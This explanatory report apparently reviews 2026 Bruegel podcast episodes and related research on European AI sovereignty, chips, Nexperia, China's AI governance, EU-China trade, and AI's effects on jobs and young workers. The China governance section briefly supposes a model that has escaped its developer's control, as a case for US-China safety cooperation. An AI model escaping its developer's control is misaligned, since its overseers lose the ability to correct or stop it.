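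An AI consortium would also depend on foreign suppliers for its most important component, advanced chips. ICLE, a US research centre for law and economics, expects shortages of these chips, memory and packaging to last through at least 2027, and the largest buyers have already signed long-term contracts for much of the supply. Europe would be buying late, and most of its money would go to Nvidia. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* similarly argues that pooling demand could leave the EU paying the computing bills of the companies it wants to depend on less.

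The most important difference between aircraft and AI may be how quickly products become outdated. An airliner stays on sale for decades, so Airbus had time to lose money, learn and win customers. A leading AI model is out of date within a year, and the chips that trained it are outdated soon after. Shared data centres that researchers and companies can use for many purposes would stay useful for longer than a shared European model. CERRE's *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration* (2026) notes that people have also called for an "Airbus of" chips, cloud, batteries and satellites.

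Martens was more sceptical about catching up in October 2024, when he wrote that the EU's supercomputers were not suited to AI modelling and that matching the leaders would cost more than EU budgets could cover. By May 2026 he and García-Herrero were asking for a strategy to close the compute gap, though they still described Europe as "unlikely to catch up" in the subtitle of their June paper. According to a Bruegel policy brief from September, money won't be enough without faster permits and grid access.

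### Develop AI or adopt it

Mariniello thinks the EU is wrong to compete for the lead in AI development. In Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (February 2026), he argued that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it follows, because European companies can build biased models too, and any company will obey the law if the penalties are high enough. He also expects any lead in AI development to be short-lived, because computing becomes more efficient and competitors can train on a leading model's output, as DeepSeek reportedly did with OpenAI's. He therefore thinks Europe should put more effort into using AI well in its industries, with models that companies fine-tune on small, specific datasets for their own needs.

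The June order exposed a gap in the first argument. EU law can punish Anthropic for breaking European rules, but it can't compel the US government to let Anthropic serve Europeans. Mariniello had partly anticipated this. He would still invest in enough compute to keep the European economy running through a disruption, though he doesn't estimate how much, which a government would need to know. He also favours open-source AI. Nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, but the company needs chips to run it.

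Dubach's distinction between the average outcome and the extreme loss explains much of the disagreement. In most years, renting American AI is cheaper than building a European version. Supporters of a large build-out worry about the year when American AI isn't available. Negele argues that data centres on European soil would give governments bargaining power even if American companies owned them, because Europe could threaten to shut them down. Kaltheuner doubts that this threat would restrain a US administration that has already acted against its own economic interest. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the help with energy and permits that the proposal offers American cloud companies.

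The case for development becomes stronger if the best models keep extending their lead. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, from June 2026, reports that Google DeepMind had fallen further behind Anthropic and OpenAI over the previous year. If even Google struggles to keep up, a European newcomer has little chance, but companies without the best models would also lose more. Further cut-offs, or sharp price rises for customers who can't switch, would also strengthen the case for development.

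Mariniello's case is stronger if followers stay a few months behind, as Raschka's figure suggests they do, and if European companies that adopt foreign AI become measurably more productive. SUERF's *Europe's position in the global AI landscape*, based on a European Investment Bank report, describes Europe as well placed for such gains because of its industrial base. Calcara (2026) likewise sees value moving from frontier models to applications and wants Europe to secure access to key inputs instead of copying the whole stack. These are forecasts rather than measured gains. Relying on followers is also a problem because the best of them are Chinese. In October, Bruegel published a comment saying that a Chinese move to limit foreign use of China's models could show Europe the need to develop more of its own.

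García-Herrero and Martens's views are closer to Mariniello's than the titles of their papers suggest. They too recommend open-source AI and specialisation, for example in cars and climate modelling. They ask, but do not answer, whether that would make Europe sovereign or only less dependent.

### The critical-technologies study

In *How do China, the US, and the EU fare in critical technologies?*, released on 25 June 2025, a year before the AI stack episode, Zhan and García-Herrero compared the three in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing with their guest, Claudio Feijóo. The episode notes link to two working papers that García-Herrero wrote with two colleagues. The notes also disclose EU research funding.

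For the first, García-Herrero, Krystyanczuk and Schindowski (2025) used large language models to search patents for "radical novelties" in *Radical novelties in critical technologies and spillovers*. A patent counts as one if no similar patent came before it and at least five later patents repeat the idea. They then measured how long an idea from one economy took to appear in another's patents.

| Technology | Which economy leads in radical novelties |
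|---|---|
| Quantum computing | The United States, clearly, with China and the EU at a similar level |
| AI | The United States, slightly; clearly in generative AI, while China leads in some subfields such as aerial vehicles |
| Semiconductors | China in more subfields, but not in design, which adds the most value |

The EU was by far the slowest to replicate American and Chinese ideas, while the US and China replicated European ones fairly quickly. This counts against Mariniello's strategy, which depends on Europe using other countries' inventions well. The evidence is not conclusive, because a factory can use a new AI system without anyone in Europe patenting something similar.

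Counting repeated patents is a better test than counting all patents, since most filings lead to nothing. But the method misses inventions that companies keep secret or publish without patenting, including much of the work on generative AI. It also undercounts recent inventions, which have had less time to be imitated five times. US export controls restrict chips and equipment, but anyone can still read a patent, so the researchers need not have been surprised that ideas moved quickly between the United States and China.

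### Nexperia and Europe's chip policy

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips, many of them for cars. On 29 September 2025 the US government extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist, which included Wingtech. The next day the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

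China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's operations in China, where the company packages most of its chips. Carmakers soon warned that they would have to stop production. Beijing later relaxed the ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the company's Dutch and Chinese halves kept fighting over supplies and control. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company's management and left Zhang suspended.

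The podcast covered the Nexperia case on 3 December 2025 with Marc Hijink, a Dutch journalist. Bruegel's *Inside the Nexperia crisis* (2025) describes it as a collision between a corporate governance dispute, US export controls, Chinese industrial policy and Europe's interest in technology sovereignty. Technology sovereignty here means Europe's ability to obtain and control key technologies without relying on a supplier that another government can cut off. The Dutch government had legal power over the head office, but China controlled a stage of production that the carmakers could not quickly replace.

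The chips in question were cheap and old-fashioned, so a European factory for the most advanced chips would not have helped. The EU nevertheless aims to have 20 percent of the world's leading-edge chipmaking by 2030. In *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, Schenk (2026) writes that its share is zero and would rather see Europe make itself indispensable to others. The Dutch company ASML is already indispensable because it is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. But ASML's position gives Europe only limited freedom. According to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy*, a US bill would ban ASML from selling lithography systems to China, which accounted for 33 percent of ASML's sales in 2025. Export controls are also decided nationally, so the US can put pressure on the Dutch government directly and leave the EU out.

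### China's AI governance

The episode of 30 September 2026, with Kristy Loke, covered how China governs AI and what that means for AI safety, coordination with the United States and Europe's role. China has no single law comparable to the AI Act. It has issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-made content. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, discussed this modular approach and its deliberate uncertainty in Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*. Chinese regulators can respond faster than the EU, which needed new legislation just to change the AI Act's dates, but companies and citizens in China have less protection against officials who change their minds.

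The safety value of Chinese rules is hard to judge from outside. A label on AI-made content, for example, helps people recognise a fake but can also help the authorities trace who made it. Sandvall, Pomortseva and Kämpe (2026) interviewed Tom Abram about where the EU and China could cooperate. Technical safety and content labelling are the more promising areas, while the two sides differ more deeply over state authority and individual rights. Technical safety is easier because researchers who disagree about free speech can still agree on how to test whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

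The United States and China have reached one narrow agreement of this kind. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Further cooperation requires each government to believe that the other will not use shared safety work to catch up or to slow it down. Cooperation is most plausible where an accident would hurt both countries and the shared information has little commercial value, such as warnings about a model that has escaped its developer's control. Politics have moved away from cooperation. A September comment from Bruegel describes a US attempt to force a split with China over AI models, which leaves allies in a "no-win bind".

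Two more Bruegel analyses, published on 10 September and 20 October, describe China's international aims. Beijing wants control at home and wide use of its AI abroad, and it plans to export rules and models before chips. That order makes sense given Huawei's weaknesses, because foreign developers can already download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia hardware. But if China limits foreign use of its models, it will undermine this plan.

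### Trade with China

The podcast discussed Europe's trade deficit with China in January, April and June 2026, and again on 25 November with the Chinese economist Guo Kai. Bruegel's February newsletter, *Europe needs a broader trade-defence toolkit against a mounting China shock* (2026), predicted an EU deficit of €400 billion for 2025, more than double the pre-pandemic level. By the summer the reported figure was closer to €360 billion, and all 27 member states were in deficit for the first time, according to Sinica Podcast's *China Shock 2.0*.

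One explanation is Chinese overcapacity. China's factories make more than its consumers buy, helped by subsidies and, according to many economists, an undervalued currency. *China’s Yuan and Europe’s industry* (2026) lists both as possible causes and raises the possibility that Chinese companies are simply more productive. US tariffs may add to the problem. The April episode, *Exploring Chinese trade deflection* (2026), covered a study of how many goods China redirects to Europe when it can no longer sell them to Americans.

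The other explanation is that energy prices jumped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and European producers raised their prices while Chinese prices were falling. Suppose a European and a Chinese machine both cost €100, then the first rises to €120 and the second falls to €95. The Chinese machine is now 21 percent cheaper, even if neither company has become any better at making it. Most of that difference comes from the European price increase. A stronger yuan would cancel out the difference, so the argument about energy also involves China's currency.

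Bruegel's newsletter combines the two explanations and gives a reason to doubt that European weakness is enough by itself. The euro area still had a surplus of more than €400 billion with the rest of the world. If its products had just become too expensive, it should be losing sales everywhere, although weak spending at home also produces a surplus. The range of industries under pressure is further evidence that European weakness is not the whole explanation. *Europe's China shock 2.0*, the June episode, mentions chemicals, where energy is a large cost, but also pharmaceuticals and cars, where it matters much less.

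The causes call for different remedies. Cheaper energy and better grids would help European manufacturers and data centres whatever China does, but both would take years. Tariffs work faster, but the June notes list two obstacles to using them, disagreement among member states and possible Chinese retaliation. China retaliated within four days in the Nexperia dispute.

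## Episodes on AI, jobs and productivity

Mariniello's advice to adopt AI rather than compete in developing it only works if European companies produce more with it. A company that needs fewer hours of work for the same output can sell more or employ fewer people, so productivity and jobs are hard to discuss separately. Two episodes about work from the summer of 2026 discuss AI, and an older playlist contains several more.

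### How AI affects employment and output

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so increase demand for labour. New technology also creates new tasks, such as checking what a model has written. Companies may change how they hire long before they dismiss anyone, because the easiest way to shrink a team is not to replace people who leave.

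Large savings on some tasks add up to a much smaller gain for the whole economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can help with tasks that make up 25 percent of an economy's labour costs, that companies use it for half of those tasks, and that it cuts the cost of that half by 40 percent. The total saving is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 5 percent. If everyone spends the time saved on equally useful work, output rises by about 5.3 percent, or roughly half a percent a year over a decade. Even if AI did that half for free, the saving would be only 12.5 percent, because the rest of the work would cost as much as before. But the 25 percent share grows as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work.

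In the same example, 95 workers can now produce what 100 did. The other five keep their jobs only if customers buy about 5 percent more, and customers usually buy more when prices fall. But Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, surveyed some 7,000 French firms between February and April and found that they expected no significant fall in their selling prices. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment.

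The gains so far are modest. Of the firms with at least 20 employees, 67 percent used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those users, or about one firm in five overall, had seen any increase in productivity. For 38 percent of firms, the main obstacle to using AI more was a lack of uses for it.

AI may already be reducing employment in computer programming. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reported that employment in programming had fallen over the previous two years in France and the United States, while the sector's value added had risen. One would expect this if AI replaced programmers faster than demand for software grew. DG Trésor concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment across the economy, because too little time has passed and companies still make only modest use of AI.

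### A shrinking workforce

Christie's guests on 17 June 2026 were three young Bruegel researchers, Maria Catarina Louro, Tillman Schenk and Théo Storella. Bruegel's *AI, demographics and China* discusses AI alongside two other long-term changes: China's industrial competition with Europe and a fall in the number of young people entering the workforce. The questions in the notes are how policymakers should prepare for a world that will outlast them and what economics can contribute.

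The effects of AI and a shrinking workforce could partly cancel each other out. If the workforce in the example above shrank by 0.5 percent a year, the economy would lose nearly 5 percent of its workers in a decade, and the gain from AI would just about make up for the loss. A country short of workers also has less reason to fear a technology that saves labour. But AI may not save labour in the jobs where workers are short. An ageing population needs more nurses and carers, while AI is better at translation and financial analysis. Retraining a translator as a nurse takes more than a few months.

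The episode's reading list is little help in weighing these effects. It includes a paper Louro co-wrote on demography and labour markets in countries that want to join the EU. The other items are about chips, data consent, China's economy and European companies in China.

### Osterman's "disposable" workers

The 22 July episode, *Are jobs disposable now?*, was about the shift from permanent jobs to less certain ones. Christie spoke to Paul Osterman, an emeritus professor at MIT, and Alexandre Mendonça, a Bruegel researcher whose dissertation was on labour markets, inequality and productivity. The questions in the notes are which industries have changed most, who benefits from part-time work and which workers lose out. The notes also mention AI as an influence on the skills workers need and immigration as an influence on how many workers are available.

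Osterman's book *Disposable Workers*, which came out in August, argues that US companies want people's work without the obligations of employing them. He surveyed more than 6,000 workers and conducted nearly 100 interviews with workers, employers and staffing agencies, according to MIT Sloan's *The Rise of the “Disposable” American Worker* (2026). By his count, 35 percent of US workers are disposable, or more than 55 million people. MIT's *How 35 percent of U.S. employees are left on the margins* (2026) gives the breakdown:

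| Group | Share of US workers |
|---|---|
| Marginal workers, who are on the payroll but have no career prospects there, such as adjunct lecturers and many part-timers | 17% |
| Contract workers, often employees of a staffing agency | 12% |
| Freelancers who work for organisations, including gig workers | 5% |

Gig workers, such as drivers for ride-hailing apps, make up little more than 1 percent of the workforce. Osterman thinks the public debate focuses too much on them and too little on marginal workers, a category he devised. Without marginal workers, his headline share would be about half as large. Some part-timers don't want a career with their employer, and it is debatable whether "disposable" is the right word for them. But Osterman reports in *The Hidden Cost of America's Disposable Workforce* that marginal workers and contractors are, on average, less satisfied than standard employees,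 whereas freelancers are more satisfied. This suggests that the category does identify worse jobs. His survey is less useful as evidence that such jobs are spreading, because it covers only one point in time.

Companies save on benefits and training this way, and they can cut staff quickly. They also get less effort from these workers, and the public may be harmed too. One study Osterman cites found higher infection rates in hospitals that used contractors for cleaning than in those that employed their own cleaners. He believes companies knowingly accept the loss of commitment, but he says he can't prove whether they are right to.

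This trend began decades ago, but Osterman expects AI to speed it up. A company that doesn't know how many people it will need in two years, or with what skills, has a reason to prefer workers it can easily let go. AI could therefore make jobs less secure even if it never eliminates any, because companies only have to think that it might. Osterman bases this prediction on companies' incentives and has not measured the effect. An uncertain company could instead postpone hiring, which would mean fewer jobs of every kind.

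Most of his remedies would make sense even without AI. He wants a federal rule that presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. He also wants stronger unions and local minimum standards for contract work. His percentages don't carry over to Europe, where employment law differs and employers have less to save on health insurance.

### Young workers in the 2026 data

Two studies published after the July episode suggest an answer to its question about who loses out. Both find that young people, who are not the group Osterman has most in mind, have fallen behind in occupations with many tasks that AI can do. Neither study is on the reading list of the June or July episode, though Bruegel could have linked to an earlier version of the American study, which came out in August 2025.

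*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a US payroll company. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from 8 October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, uses French administrative records on people starting and leaving jobs. Both compare occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or assist with.

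| | United States: Brynjolfsson and colleagues | France: Bergeaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Monthly payrolls covering 3.5 to 5 million workers, January 2021 to June 2026 | Permanent contracts started and ended in more than 1,500 occupations, January 2019 to March 2026, plus a survey of companies' AI use |
| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 |
| What the figures count | People in work | New permanent contracts |
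| Change in more exposed occupations since November 2022 | −11% | −28.3% |
| Change in less exposed occupations | +10% | −7.5% |
| Older workers | No comparable gap | A smaller gap |

The American researchers report a 19 percent shortfall in the number of young people working in the more exposed occupations. For every 100 in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, but there would have been 110 if those occupations had grown as fast as the others. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

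The gap is about 21 percentage points in both countries, but that is a coincidence, because the American figures measure employment and the French ones measure new contracts. Hiring can fall by a quarter without much change in the number of people employed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that young French people now start about 75,000 fewer permanent jobs a year in the most exposed occupations. But the number of young people's permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 percent in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so the 75,000 are not all jobs that AI has destroyed. Total employment at companies that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

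In the United States, too, the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed occupations are no more likely to lose their jobs than before, but those without a job find it harder to enter these occupations. Under Osterman's theory, companies would replace permanent staff with temporary staff. The fall in permanent hiring in France is consistent with that, but also with companies hiring fewer permanent and temporary staff alike, and figures for permanent contracts alone can't distinguish between the two.

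#### Whether AI is the cause

The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payrolls with data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Employment of young people fell in occupations where users mostly have the model do tasks for them, but there was no similar decline where they mostly use it to help with their own work. High interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously explain this difference.

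Education is the biggest reason for doubt. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 17.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates leaves the gap at 17.8 points, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts it to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together leaves a gap of 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be particularly good at the work new graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

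Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected the AI explanation in January, in response to an earlier version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the exposed and less exposed occupations had already followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But they reply that the gap was back to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since widened well beyond it, long after interest rates peaked. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, so the ADP data may overstate the national change.

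Young people's job prospects have worsened across OECD countries, but the OECD (2026) found no evidence that AI was responsible. The decline began before large language models arrived. This doesn't contradict the Stanford study, which compares young people in different occupations. AI has probably made it harder to start a career in some office jobs, but it doesn't explain the wider decline.

### The "Future of Work" playlist

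The podcast covered AI and work more directly before ChatGPT existed. Its "Future of Work" playlist has 18 episodes from Bruegel's "Future of Work and Inclusive Growth in Europe" research project, which had funding from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. *Artificial intelligence and job quality* is from 27 July 2022. Several episodes are older, and the playlist continued at least into the European Year of Skills, which began in May 2023.

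Four of the episodes have AI in their title or description. Judging by the order of the playlist, all four had appeared by July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released. Giuseppe Porcaro presented "Are robots taking our jobs?", in which Aaron Benanav, who wrote *Automation and the Future of Work*, doubted that robots would cause future employment crises. "Make AI boring again" was about whether teaching people about AI could improve their experience at work. Another episode was about whether AI changes women's jobs differently from men's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since found that American women are, on average, more exposed to AI than men.

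In the July 2022 episode, Porcaro talked with Laura Nurski and Mia Hoffmann about how technology can make work better or worse. The newer studies of young workers barely address this, because payrolls and contracts don't record whether a job has become more stressful or more closely monitored. The later episodes in the playlist were mostly about remote work, self-employment and skills shortages, although one was about whether robots should look after children and the elderly.

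### Less attention than regulation and China

In 2026 the podcast has covered AI and work less directly than AI regulation or China's AI. The June and July episodes on work link to eight items in total, none with AI in its title, while all ten texts listed for the two episodes on AI in China are about AI. The 3 June episode on the Commission's economic forecast raised the question of whether the job market was close to a bigger slump, but Bruegel's notes discuss energy prices and Brexit and don't mention AI.

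No episode in 2026 concentrated on AI and employment the way the January episode did on the EU's digital rules, although the three young researchers may have spent a good part of their 50 minutes on AI even if the notes don't show it. One likely reason for the lack of such an episode is that the podcast follows Bruegel's research, and Bruegel now lists the "Future of Work" playlist among its past series. The EU also has an AI law to enforce, while national governments make most of the decisions about unemployment benefits, training and dismissal, so there are fewer proposals from Brussels for Christie's guests to argue about.
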